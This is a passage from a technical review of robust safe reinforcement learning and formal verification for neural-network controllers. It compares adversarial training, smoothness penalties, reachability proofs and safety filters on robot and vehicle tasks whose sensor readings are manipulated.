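Liu and colleagues trained one set of policies against their maximum-cost attack and another against their maximum-reward attack. The table compares both sets with undefended policies. The cost limit was 5. Each pair lists the cost under the maximum-cost attack first and the cost under the maximum-reward attack second.

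| Task | Reward without attack: undefended / cost-trained / reward-trained | Cost, undefended | Cost, trained on maximum-cost | Cost, trained on maximum-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 506 / 498 | 184.0, 184.1 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 263 / 226 | 79.0, 78.8 | 3.0, 13.5 | 3.6, 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 615 / 596 | 65.6, 120.7 | 2.2, 5.3 | 1.0, 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 270 / 275 | 38.6, 89.2 | 1.4, 9.0 | 2.2, 1.7 |
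| Drone-Circle | 707 / 310 / 358 | 24.1, 20.0 | 0.9, 11.2 | 6.8, 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 122 / 123 | 67.4, 80.6 | 1.9, 9.0 | 5.7, 3.0 |

Training on random noise of the same size was not a substitute for adversarial training. On Car-Run, it cut the cost under random noise from 16.7 to 1.0 but left the cost under the maximum-cost attack at 184.

Training against manipulated inputs reduced the reward by between 10 and 56 per cent, even when nobody attacked. This is expected, because a policy has to give up reward to leave a margin below the cost limit. The loss depends on how cautious the undefended policy already was. With FOCOPS, the undefended Car-Circle policy was already cautious and earned a reward of 304. Training it against the maximum-reward attack left its reward at 306 and cut the cost under that attack from 48.9 to 0.8.

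Another drawback is training time, which ranged from 4 hours to 7 days per policy. Liu and colleagues also warn that the method could be costly for real robots, which would have to collect their training data under attack.

### Penalising changes in action

A cheaper method trains on accurate readings and penalises the policy if a small change in a reading would change its action. The quantity to minimise is

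$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\|o-s\|_\infty\le\epsilon}D\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,s),\,\pi(\cdot\,|\,o)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training loss, $D$ measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues proposed this smoothness penalty for policies that only maximise reward.

When Liu and colleagues added training against manipulated inputs to safe reinforcement learning, the results were poor. The cost under the maximum-cost attack fell from 184 to 13.8 on Car-Run but rose from 39 to 126 on Car-Circle. On Ant-Run, the cost under the maximum-reward attack stayed at about 120.

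The original penalty used the action-difference attack to choose the false readings. Switching to the stronger maximum-reward attack often ruined training, and on Ant-Circle the reward fell from 198 to 0.6. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the attack picking readings that look like highly rewarding situations. The penalty then teaches the policy to act in those situations as it would in its actual, less rewarding one, so it never learns to exploit them. The resulting ant had zero cost under every attack, but only because it hardly did its task.

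Smoothness penalties worked better in Fan and colleagues' demonstration study, where the cost under attack fell from 96.8 to 0.8 in one comparison. But without an attack, the smoothed policy for the drone's corridor task earned a reward of only 553, compared with 1,137 for the ordinary policy. A heavier penalty could explain both differences from the earlier results, since it would give more protection but reduce the reward more.

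Choosing $\lambda$ is therefore important, and engineers usually do it by trying many values. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead adjust it during training. They set a tolerance, such as a 10 per cent loss of return under attack. They raise $\lambda$ when the estimated loss exceeds the tolerance and lower it otherwise, as a Lagrangian method does with the multiplier on constraint violations.

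They tested this on three simulated walking robots. The table gives the return without an attack and under the most damaging of three types of attack.

| Robot | Fixed penalty: no attack → attack | Automatic penalty: no attack → attack |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 → 3,796 | 4,983 → 4,802 |
| Hopper | 3,555 → 1,129 | 2,276 → 1,074 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 → 401 | 5,763 → 3,866 |

The automatic penalty barely reduced the return on two robots and protected them much better. On Hopper, it reduced the return by a third without improving protection. All three types of attack are designed to reduce reward, and the experiments did not measure safety violations. The earlier attacks showed that a controller can keep its reward while breaking its safety rule, so we can conclude little about safety from these results.

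The tolerance does not guarantee a limit on the loss either. The Walker2d policy in the table was trained with a tolerance of 10 per cent but lost 33 per cent under attack. The method estimates the loss from an upper bound, but Andam and colleagues omit some of the bound's terms to keep training stable and estimate others from the states the policy visited. A stricter tolerance can also lower the return under attack. For one variant on HalfCheetah, tightening it from 20 to 10 per cent cut that return from 4,680 to 888.

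### Can a policy become too smooth?

A smooth policy may respond too weakly to a real hazard. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared needs at least 10 metres to stop. An abrupt controller brakes fully whenever an obstacle is within 12 metres. A smooth one starts braking at 16 metres and steadily increases to full force at 6 metres. A reading error of 0.1 metres changes the smooth controller's braking by at most 0.05 metres per second squared, but it can switch the abrupt controller's brakes fully on or off.

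If the obstacle is visible from far away, the abrupt controller stops 2 metres short of it and the smooth one 1 metre short. But if a pedestrian steps out 11 metres ahead, the abrupt controller stops with 1 metre to spare, while the smooth one hits the pedestrian at about 1.6 metres per second. The smooth controller reacts just as quickly but brakes too gently. It could compensate by driving more slowly, but it would then receive less reward.

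The experiments with safety costs hardly test this problem, because their hazards are mostly fixed boundaries and speed limits that the robot can learn in advance. Two of Liu and colleagues' smoothed policies for Ant-Run exceeded the cost limit without any attack, with costs of 5.7 and 6.6. But they had also lost about half or more of their reward, so failed training is a more likely cause than excessive smoothness.

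### False readings that drift

An attacker who wants to avoid detection might make a false position drift gradually instead of jumping around. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) limits how much the attacker's change to a reading can differ from one step to the next. The limit grows with the size of the earlier changes, so the attack can build up. In one example, a warehouse robot's position reading drifts sideways until the robot enters an area with hazardous materials.

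Their defence trains a critic to predict the worst future cost without building an attacker. If $\Omega(s')$ is the set of actions that the policy could take in the next state $s'$ when its reading is anywhere within the budget, the worst-case cost satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in\Omega(s')}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The calculation assumes the most costly of these actions at every step. It therefore also covers drifting errors within the budget, since they can only cause actions from the same set. (The training loss in the paper has a minimum where this definition has a maximum. A minimum would predict the cost under the most harmless readings, so it is presumably a misprint, but anyone who reimplements the method needs to check.)

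Training then keeps the predicted worst-case cost below the limit. It also discourages sudden changes in the distribution of rewards and correlations between rewards at different steps, to make the rewards harder for an attacker to predict.

Xu and colleagues compared TCRL with an undefended policy and with Liu and colleagues' training against the maximum-cost attack. The tasks used a ball and a car, and the table gives average costs.

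| Task | Undefended, drifting attack | Trained on maximum-cost: drifting / maximum-cost attack | TCRL: drifting / maximum-cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 25.3 / 8.6 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 29.3 / 4.6 | 1.6 / 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 / 2.7 | 2.4 / 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 30.8 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.7 |

TCRL was much safer under the drifting attack on the two ball tasks, but there was little left to improve on the car tasks. The paper's claim of a cost reduction of up to 190 times comes from comparing TCRL's cost of 0.18 on Car-Run with 34.5 for a policy trained on random noise. The policy trained on the maximum-cost attack had already reached 0.36 on that task.

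Under the maximum-cost attack, TCRL had the higher cost on all four tasks, so each defence was better against the kind of attack it was designed for. With no attack, TCRL earned 7 to 17 per cent less reward than the undefended policy, a smaller loss than that of Liu and colleagues' policies.

The worst-case critic provided most of the safety. Without it, the cost under the drifting attack rose to between 4.8 and 27.6. Without the two reward constraints, the cost stayed below 3 on every task, but the policy earned less reward.

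### Contests over an STL score

Several methods put an STL score inside a max-min problem, but their adversaries change the physical situation rather than the sensor readings. In *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2020) train two neural networks against each other. The attacker creates difficult situations and is trained to lower the STL score, while the defender controls the system and is trained to raise it. Both networks receive the true state, and the defender is updated twice for each attacker update.

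In Bortolussi and colleagues' cart-pole test, the attacker controls the friction of the track and the position of a target that the cart must follow. In their platooning test, the attacker drives the car in front, and the defender must keep the distance between the two cars within set limits. On the cart-pole, the defender met both its distance and angle requirements from all 1,000 random starting states, while a classical controller failed in a few cases. But the defender had trained against this same attacker, and Bortolussi and colleagues say their method gives no worst-case guarantee.

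The training objective sums the scores of half-second windows, so good stretches can offset a violation, as with other summed rewards. Bortolussi and colleagues chose it because scoring the whole run at once would penalise a controller for one bad stretch even if it did well elsewhere. The cart-pole defender also chattered, switching its commands rapidly back and forth. A controller that responds so sharply to small changes in the true state may well be sensitive to small errors in its readings.

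In *Worst-case Satisfaction of STL Specifications Using Feedforward Neural Network Controllers* (2020), Yaghoubi and Fainekos train a controller for its worst starting conditions. A falsifier searches for the starting condition with the lowest STL score, and a method based on Lagrange multipliers adjusts the network to raise that score. On models of a vehicle and a quadrotor, this cut training time by more than half compared with a baseline. *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) also searches for starting states and environments that lead to violations, then continues training on them.

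There still appears to be no published method that trains an STL-specified policy against altered sensor readings. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) addresses a different problem, enforcing STL formulas while a robot is still learning. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) trains under a safety constraint against an adversary, but the adversary acts on the dynamics.

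Nothing obvious prevents training against manipulated inputs from keeping the controller safe, since a simulator can score the true state while feeding the policy false readings. The memory that many STL policies need is one complication. If the controller uses its GPS readings to work out whether it has visited region A, an attacker who falsifies those readings can make it skip the visit.

### Attackers the controller has not met

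In theory, training against a single attacker is enough if it is the most damaging one permitted. Liu and colleagues point out that a policy that stays within its cost limit under that attacker does so under all the others. But their own results show that the maximum-cost attack was not the most damaging. On Car-Circle, the policy trained on that attack had a cost of 1.4 under it and 9.0 under the maximum-reward attack. On five of the six tasks, the same type of policy was below the limit of 5 under the maximum-cost attack and above it under the maximum-reward attack. TCRL's results have the same pattern, since the drifting attack that Xu and colleagues call "worst-case" did less damage to TCRL than the maximum-cost attack on every task.

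These attacks fall short because they rely on a critic's estimates of future cost or reward, and because they search for a bad reading in small steps that can end at a local maximum. The drifting attack also gives more weight to lowering the reward than to raising the cost, yet TCRL's reward was higher under this attack than without one on all four tasks.

Protection carried over better to weaker attacks. Liu and colleagues' trained policies all stayed within the limit under random noise, and the action-difference attack pushed only the Drone-Circle policies over it, with costs of 7.6 and 12.3. In Fan and colleagues' study, adversarial training helped against random noise of the same size, but their new demonstration-based attack still produced a cost of 65 to 72 on the car's circle task.

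Testing against more attackers gives better evidence. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each policy they evaluated, while earlier studies used 30, 50 or 216. Training one of their policies takes about three hours, but attacking it this thoroughly takes 1,382 processor-hours. However, for each method they reported the policy that did best under attack, so the results look somewhat better than they would against a fresh set of attackers.

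Liu and colleagues also trained and tested with the same $\epsilon$, so their results do not show what happens when an attacker can change the readings slightly more. Within that limit, a policy with 40 sensor readings has a 40-dimensional range of possible false readings at every step, and even thousands of attackers try very few of them. Ruling out a successful attack among the rest requires a calculation that covers the whole range at once.

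## Can safety be proved for every manipulation up to a given size?

Safety can be proved for every manipulation up to a given size when the controller is small and the system has an accurate model. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) proved that a simulated aircraft steering by camera stays on its runway for 20 seconds as long as its camera system's errors stay within stated limits.

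A proof of this kind works with sets of states instead of single runs. The most common method repeats three steps:

1. Bound every action that the network could output for any permitted reading.
2. Use those bounds and the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the system could enter next.
3. Check that set against the safety formula, then start again from it.

### One step by hand

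Take the smooth cart, which approaches the wall at a speed proportional to its distance reading minus 3 metres. Suppose it picks a new speed once a second by the rule

$$v=\tfrac12\max(0,\,o-3),$$

where $o$ is the reading. This is a neural network with a single ReLU neuron, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The cart starts between 7 and 8 metres from the wall, each reading may be off by up to 0.1 metres, and the cart must always stay more than 2 metres away.

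The reading is between 6.9 and 8.1, so the speed is between 1.95 and 2.55 metres per second. After one second, the cart is between 7 − 2.55 = 4.45 and 8 − 1.95 = 6.05 metres away. That whole range is above 2, so the first second is safe. The table continues the calculation and compares the calculated ranges with the distances actually possible, with all ranges rounded outwards.

| Time (s) | Interval calculation (m) | Really possible (m) |
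|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 8 | 7 to 8 |
| 1 | 4.45 to 6.05 | 4.95 to 5.55 |
| 2 | 2.87 to 5.38 | 3.92 to 4.33 |
| 3 | 1.63 to 5.38 | 3.41 to 3.72 |

The proof fails at second 3 because the computed range includes distances below 2 metres. The cart is actually safe, since it can't be closer than 3.41 metres by then.

### Why the computed set grows

The value of 4.45 metres comes from combining a starting distance of 7 metres with a speed of 2.55 metres per second. These can't occur together, because that speed requires a reading of 8.1 and a cart at 7 metres can't get a reading above 7.1. Interval arithmetic doesn't track the connection between distance and speed, and the error grows with every step.

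One remedy is to carry formulas through the calculation instead of numbers. If $e$ is the reading error, the cart's next distance is

$$d'=d-\tfrac12(d+e-3)=\tfrac12 d+1.5-\tfrac12 e,$$

and putting in the ranges of $d$ and $e$ gives exactly 4.95 to 5.55 metres.

This is exact only while the neuron's input stays positive. If the input $z$ could be anything from −1 to 1, no single line matches the output, so a verifier bounds it between two lines. The upper line is $(z+1)/2$, which is 0.5 at $z=0$, where the true output is 0. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), describes how current verifiers remove such errors by branch and bound. They split the problem into one case where $z$ is negative and one where it is positive, and the neuron's output is a straight line in each. The number of cases can double with every neuron split, however.

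Splitting the set of starting states also tightens the bounds. With ten slices of 10 centimetres each, even plain intervals bound the cart's position after one second between 4.9 and 5.6 metres, which is nearly exact. But ten slices in each of the twelve dimensions of a drone's state would make a trillion boxes.

The shape of the stored set causes a different error, called wrapping. Suppose a tool stores every set as an upright box, starting with a square, and the system turns its state by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the turned square has twice the square's area. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the box has 256 times its area.

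Tools can use more flexible shapes. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) describes Taylor models, which combine a polynomial in the starting state with an interval for the remaining error. Taylor models can follow curved sets, but their error intervals also grow. For example, if two polynomials each range from −2 to 2 and each has an error of up to 0.1, their product has an error of up to 0.41.

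### Why the failure is "unknown" and not a false proof

All these errors enlarge the computed set, so it contains every state the system can reach and usually some that it can't. If the computed set doesn't overlap the unsafe region, the system can't reach that region. If they do overlap, the overlap may consist entirely of states the system can't reach, so the tool reports "unknown".

When one tool can't determine whether a controller is safe, another tool or a finer split of the starting states sometimes can. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the July results for the neural-controller category of the yearly verification competition. On one double pendulum, the tool CORA reported "unknown" after 6 seconds. CROWN-Reach proved the same controller safe in 67 seconds by splitting the starting states into 225 boxes, and JuliaReach did so in 14 minutes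 with 72 boxes.

Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, splits states at later time steps as well as at the start. In two tests with 96 pieces each, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states. In 12 problems from the 2025 competition, converted to discrete time, eight requirements held, and CLIPPER proved six of them. It returned no result for a drone with twelve state variables or for a docking spacecraft.

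An engineer can use such a tool to measure resistance to manipulation by raising $\epsilon$ until the proof fails. The true limit is at least the last $\epsilon$ for which the proof succeeded, and at most the size of any successful attack found by search. If these bounds are far apart, either the proof method is too crude or the attack is too weak.

### From "always avoid" to a full formula

The three steps are enough to check the formula "always avoid region $A$ for $T$ seconds", because it holds if no reachable set up to time $T$ touches $A$. Checking other formulas takes more bookkeeping.

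"Eventually" is harder because runs may succeed at different times. Suppose a cart must pass through a gate within 3 seconds. From one starting position it is in the gate only at second 1, and from another only at second 2. Both runs satisfy the formula, but the set of possible positions is never entirely inside the gate. Akinwande and colleagues define success so that each start may reach the goal at its own time, but their check passes only if the entire set is inside at the same moment. Splitting the starting states helps because each piece can then pass the check at a different moment.

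*Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2025) checks nested formulas using three truth values. A predicate is true at a given moment if the whole reachable set satisfies it, false if no part does, and undetermined otherwise. A formula with an undetermined part can still be true or false, since "false and undetermined" is false and "true or undetermined" is true.

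The braking rule requires a cart that comes within 3.5 metres of the wall to slow almost to a halt within 2 seconds. If the whole reachable set is further away than 3.5 metres, the rule holds at that moment whatever the speed. If the set straddles 3.5 metres, the rule still holds if the whole set has nearly stopped at some moment in the next 2 seconds. Otherwise the result is undetermined. Besset and colleagues then trace which reachable sets made it undetermined and recompute only those more finely.

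This logic can leave even obvious truths undetermined, such as "the cart is within 4 metres or it is not". If the reachable set includes distances on both sides of 4 metres, both halves of that statement are undetermined, and so is the whole. Besset and colleagues tested their method on an oscillator without a neural controller. The logic doesn't depend on where the reachable sets come from, though wide sets from a network would leave more verdicts undetermined.

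A different method turns the formula itself into a neural network. An STL score consists of minima and maxima, and ReLU neurons can compute both exactly:

$$\min(a,b)=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\qquad \max(a,b)=a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a).$$

If the plant model is also a network, one can chain a copy of the controller and the plant for each time step and attach the formula at the end to form one large network. This network takes the starting state and all the reading errors as inputs and outputs the robustness score of the true run. A verifier then bounds that score. If its lowest possible value is positive, the formula holds for every permitted manipulation.

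*A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (2023) uses this construction for learned controllers and general STL formulas.

For the cart, carrying formulas through the chain gives a lowest score of 1.41 for the rule "always more than 2 metres" over 3 seconds, which proves the rule holds with a margin. Plain intervals give −0.37, which leaves the answer unknown. Rules that cover more time need a longer chain. The braking rule covers 62 seconds, so a controller that acts 50 times a second would need about 3,100 copies, and the bounds would probably become useless long before the end.

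Combining the results for parts of a formula can also give wrong answers. In *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) look for the states from which some controller could satisfy a formula. From some states, a robot may be able to reach either A or B in time, but not both in one trip. Intersecting the sets of starting states for A and B would wrongly include those states. Their method instead computes a separate set for each order of visits, of which there are 120 for five goals, and assumes no disturbances.

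When the controller is fixed and an attacker manipulates its sensor inputs, "A and B" can be proved one part at a time. If the robot reaches A under every manipulation and reaches B under every manipulation, then it always reaches both. "Or" is harder because some manipulations may send the robot to A and the rest to B. "A or B" then always holds, even though neither part can be proved alone.

In *An Operator-based approach to STL*, Rousseas and Dimarogonas (2026) regard nesting as a main limitation of existing verification methods and propose rules for building the solution of a nested formula from the solutions of its parts.

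### A proof without a time limit

The smooth cart has a much shorter proof. Suppose it is at least 2.9 metres from the wall. If its reading is 3 or less, it stays where it is. If the reading is higher, its next distance is at least

$$\tfrac12\times2.9+1.5-\tfrac12\times0.1=2.9.$$

So a cart that starts at least 2.9 metres away never comes closer than that, however long it runs, provided the errors stay within 0.1 metres. The region "at least 2.9 metres" is a certificate, and checking it means analysing one step instead of thousands.

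For a neural controller with many state variables, nobody can guess such a region. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes research that trains a second neural network to represent the certificate. The training uses samples, so it proves nothing by itself. A solver then searches the full model for a state where the certificate fails, and if there is none, the proof is complete. The method can also handle general temporal requirements, but the certificate must meet different conditions for each kind.

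### Working backwards from failure

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from failure instead of pushing a growing set forwards. It gives each point on a grid of states a value, which is the smallest safety margin the system could have from that state onwards if the errors are as harmful as possible.

Let $l(x)$ be the margin in state $x$, which is positive when the system is safe and zero or negative when it has failed. At the final time $T$, the value is simply $V(x,T)=l(x)$. The calculation then goes back in small time steps $\Delta t$:

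$$V(x,t)=\min\Big\{l(x),\ \min_{|e|\le\bar e}V\big(x+f(x,\pi(x+e))\,\Delta t,\ t+\Delta t\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $f$ gives the rate at which the state changes, $\pi$ is the controller, and $\bar e$ is the largest permitted error. The controller acts on the false state $x+e$, but the plant moves from the true state $x$. As the steps shrink, this becomes a differential equation that standard software can solve.

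If $V(x,0)$ is positive, no permitted sequence of errors leads from $x$ to failure. In STL terms, $V(x,0)$ is the lowest score that "always $l>0$" can get when starting from $x$.

The method usually computes the best possible controller and assumes this controller has access to the true state. Lin and colleagues avoid that assumption by fixing the controller beforehand. Sensors, controller and plant then form one system whose only free inputs are the errors and any disturbances, such as wind.

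For a simple controller, software can find the worst error exactly. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues compute bounds on its actions with the verifier α,β-CROWN, then assume the worst action within those bounds. The network might never take that action, so this method can label a safe state unsafe, but not the reverse. The calculation on the grid also has a small numerical error, which they do not bound.

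### The camera-guided aircraft

The aircraft in Lin and colleagues' main example taxis at 5 metres per second. A neural network looks at images from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, $\hat p$, and its heading error, $\hat\theta$. A short formula turns these into a turning rate:

$$u=\tan(-0.013\,\hat p-0.44\,\hat\theta).$$

The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centreline. Lin and colleagues set the permitted errors by running the network on test images from a flight simulator and choosing bounds that cover a given share of the observed errors.

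Starting on the centreline, the aircraft is provably safe for bounds that cover up to 99.68 per cent of those errors, but unsafe at 99.7 per cent. Most set-based methods leave a much wider gap between the largest bound proved safe and the smallest shown to be unsafe. Each calculation took at most 2 seconds on a grid of about a million points.

The 99.68 per cent is the share of image errors within the bounds, not the probability of a safe trip. If the controller used one image a second and the errors were independent, about 6 per cent of 20-second trips would contain at least one error outside the bounds. The aircraft might well survive such an error, but the proof would not cover that trip.

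Lin and colleagues also used the calculation to improve the controller. They varied the two constants in the steering formula and found settings that are safe at 99.7 per cent. The calculation also showed how bad settings fail. If the controller reacts too strongly to its estimated distance from the centreline, a false estimate makes it overcorrect and leave the runway. If it relies too much on its estimated heading, it can drift off while its estimates show it aligned with the centreline.

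### A rover in the dark

Lin and colleagues' second example is a rover that drives among obstacles with its headlights off. The uncertainty in its position grows by 0.1 metres in each direction for every second it drives in the dark. They analysed a conventional planning controller and a neural network trained to imitate it. The analysis found more unsafe starting states for the network, partly because the network imitates imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its output are loose.

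Random simulation of the planning controller, with 10,000 runs from every point on the grid, missed many states from which a collision is possible. For several of these states, the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation produced the errors that cause the crash. The random results hardly changed after the first 1,000 runs, so a tester would have had good reason to think they were complete. Random simulation misses these states because harmful errors have to push in the same direction at the right moments, and random errors mostly cancel out.

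The new method was compared with NNV 2.0, a widely used set-based tool from 2023, on a simplified rover with one obstacle. Both methods analysed the same network, with errors of up to 0.5 metres in position and 0.1 radians in heading. NNV's unsafe set was 1.9 times as large as the new method's after half a second and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds, as the wrapping error built up. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the new method took under half a minute on a graphics card. A tighter setting of NNV reduced the ratio after one second from 2.4 to 2.0 but became impractical for longer runs.

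Grids are practical only for systems with few dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, three dimensions need a million points and four need 100 million. The twelve-variable drone would need $10^{24}$, which no computer can store. Set-based tools give looser bounds, but they can at least be tried on a system of that size.

### Checking every attack on a finite system

If a system has finitely many states, a program called a model checker can explore all its possible behaviour. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, do this for trained policies whose observations are whole numbers. In each state, they list every reading the attacker could produce and the action the policy would take in response to each. The attacker chooses among these actions by choosing the reading. The model checker then computes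 the highest probability of a bad outcome that any sequence of choices can cause.

They compared this worst case with two actual attacks, one aimed at the specific outcome and one standard gradient attack. Without an attack, each outcome in the table has zero probability.

| Bad outcome | Altered reading | Worst case | Targeted attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger aboard | Fuel, by up to 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
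| Trader goes bankrupt | Selling price, by up to 1 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Taxi drives around forever with a passenger | "Done" signal, by up to 1 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi drives around forever without one | "Done" signal, by up to 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The gradient attack found nothing in any of these four cases, so someone who relied on it would have judged them all safe. Only the last is safe, and its zero in the worst-case column is a proof that no permitted change to that reading can cause the outcome.

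Gross and colleagues also retrained the taxi policy against the targeted attack on the "done" signal. That attack then had no effect, but attacks on each of the other readings now always succeeded. This fits the earlier evidence that adversarial training protects best against the attack used in training.

The method uses a logic for probabilities instead of STL, and it covers changes to one reading at a time. Its checks took at most about a minute, but the taxi problem is small, with a fuel tank that holds only ten units. The method quickly runs out of memory as the number of states grows, and continuous quantities such as speed must be rounded before it can be applied.

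### What current tools can prove

The 2026 competition is the best evidence of what set-based tools can do with neural controllers. Its 12 problems include cars, pendulums, aircraft and a spacecraft, some of them in several versions. Teams chose which versions to enter, so the totals differ between teams.

| Tool | Proved | Disproved | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
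| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

CORA's proof for a cart that balances a pole covers only a reduced set of starting states. The docking spacecraft problem remains unsolved, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its unusual safety rule, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target.

What can be proved about the drone, and how quickly, depends heavily on the method. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the drone reaches and holds its target altitude. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 boxes and almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove it only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

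All the networks have fewer than a thousand neurons and at most 12 inputs, so none of them processes camera images. They also receive the true state, so the results don't directly cover manipulated sensors. The extension is simple in principle, since the tool only has to widen the network's input by $\epsilon$ at every step. But that makes every later set larger, so the tool would return "unknown" in some cases where it now finds a proof.

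Training can make a controller easier to verify. One of the problems has two networks that steer a robot past an obstacle, one trained ordinarily and one trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary network and 2 seconds to verify the set-trained one. JuliaReach and immrax could prove only the set-trained network safe. A network that responds smoothly to its inputs has tighter output bounds, so training against manipulation may make a controller both harder to attack and easier to verify.

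### Where the assumptions can fail

A proof covers only the equations that model the machine, and small changes to those equations can change the result. For the competition's simple pendulum, three tools proved that the controller meets the requirement if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. With the same network, immrax, which assumes that the command changes continuously, found a violation. The requirement also fails with that network in Akinwande and colleagues' version, where the pendulum moves in discrete steps too. Engineers can allow for unknown friction or wind by adding a bounded disturbance, but this enlarges the sets, and the bound comes from measurement or judgement.

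The aircraft proof also leaves out the camera. Lin and colleagues replace the image and the network that processes it with the true state plus a bounded error. They note that this loses no generality, because a large enough bound will contain every error that occurs, but that bound is hard to know. Their proof doesn't cover how a change in the image alters the estimate, and they leave detailed camera models to future work.

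The proof covers deliberate errors as fully as accidental ones if they stay within the bounds, because it assumes the most harmful error at every moment. But the bounds come from the network's mistakes on ordinary simulated images, and an attacker has no reason to stay within them. In the attack experiments, carefully chosen changes misled networks far more than random changes of the same size. A few altered pixels or false markings on the tarmac might therefore produce an estimate further off than any in the test set. Ruling that out for small changes to the image would require bounding the image network's output over all those changes, from every position on the runway.

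A direct reading, such as the cart's distance, avoids this problem because $\epsilon$ applies to the reading itself. Someone still has to justify the choice of $\epsilon$, and a value large enough to cover spoofed GPS or a lidar attack that deletes an object would be too large to be useful.

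## Can a safety filter work when it reads the same manipulated sensors?

A safety filter can keep a system safe despite manipulated sensors if it accounts for every true state that could have produced the readings. Most filters treat the readings as correct, so an attack that misleads the controller also misleads the filter.

A filter sits between the learned controller and the actuators. It passes most actions through unchanged and replaces only those that could lead to an unsafe state. Its safety proof doesn't depend on how the neural network works, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

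### How a filter overrides an action

The most common type of safety filter applies the barrier condition from BarrierNet, but as a separate component that works with any controller. For the cart that must stay more than 2 metres from the wall, that condition was $v\le\tfrac12(d-2)$. If a learned controller always commands 2 metres per second, the filter leaves the speed unchanged while the cart is more than 6 metres from the wall and lowers it when the cart is closer.

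For a general system $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, the engineer picks a function $h$ that is positive in safe states, called a control barrier function. The action $u$ must then satisfy

$$a(x)+b(x)\,u\ \ge\ 0,\qquad a(x)=\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x)+\alpha(h(x)),\qquad b(x)=\nabla h(x)\cdot g(x).$$

The term $b(x)u$ is the action's effect on the safety margin. The term $a(x)$ is the change in the margin without any action, plus an allowance $\alpha(h(x))$ that lets the margin shrink faster when the margin is large. For the cart, $a=\tfrac12(d-2)$, $b=-1$ and $u=v$. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed.

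If the distance sensor reads 0.1 metres too high, the filter permits $v\le\tfrac12(d+0.1-2)$, and the cart ends up 1.9 metres from the wall. If an attacker freezes the reading at 8 metres, the speed limit stays at 3 metres per second, so the filter lets a cart travelling at 2 metres per second drive into the wall.

### Adding a margin for small errors

If every estimate of the state is off by at most $\epsilon$, the filter can require a larger safety margin. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use the condition

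$$a(\hat x)+b(\hat x)\,u\ \ge\ \epsilon\,\big(L_a+L_b\lVert u\rVert\big),$$

where $\hat x$ is the estimated state, and $L_a$ and $L_b$ limit how fast $a$ and $b$ can change with the state. The required margin grows with the size of the action because a filter that is wrong about the state may also be wrong about what a strong action will do. For the cart, $L_a=\tfrac12$ and $L_b=0$, so an error limit of 0.1 gives $v\le\tfrac12(\hat d-2.1)$. Even if the sensor always reads 0.1 metres too high, the cart stays at or beyond the 2-metre line.

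The stricter condition can leave no permitted action. Without actuator limits, Dean and colleagues show that one exists if

$$\epsilon<\max\Big\{\frac{\lVert b(\hat x)\rVert}{L_b},\ \frac{a(\hat x)}{L_a}\Big\}.$$

The filter can always find an action that meets its condition only if the actuators influence the margin strongly enough or the system is safe enough without any action. Actuator limits make the problem worse. If the cart stands at 2.05 metres with an accurate reading, the condition requires it to back away at 0.025 metres per second. A cart without reverse gear can't do that, although standing still would be safe. Engineers often let the filter violate its condition at a large penalty so that it always returns an action, but the filter then no longer guarantees safety.

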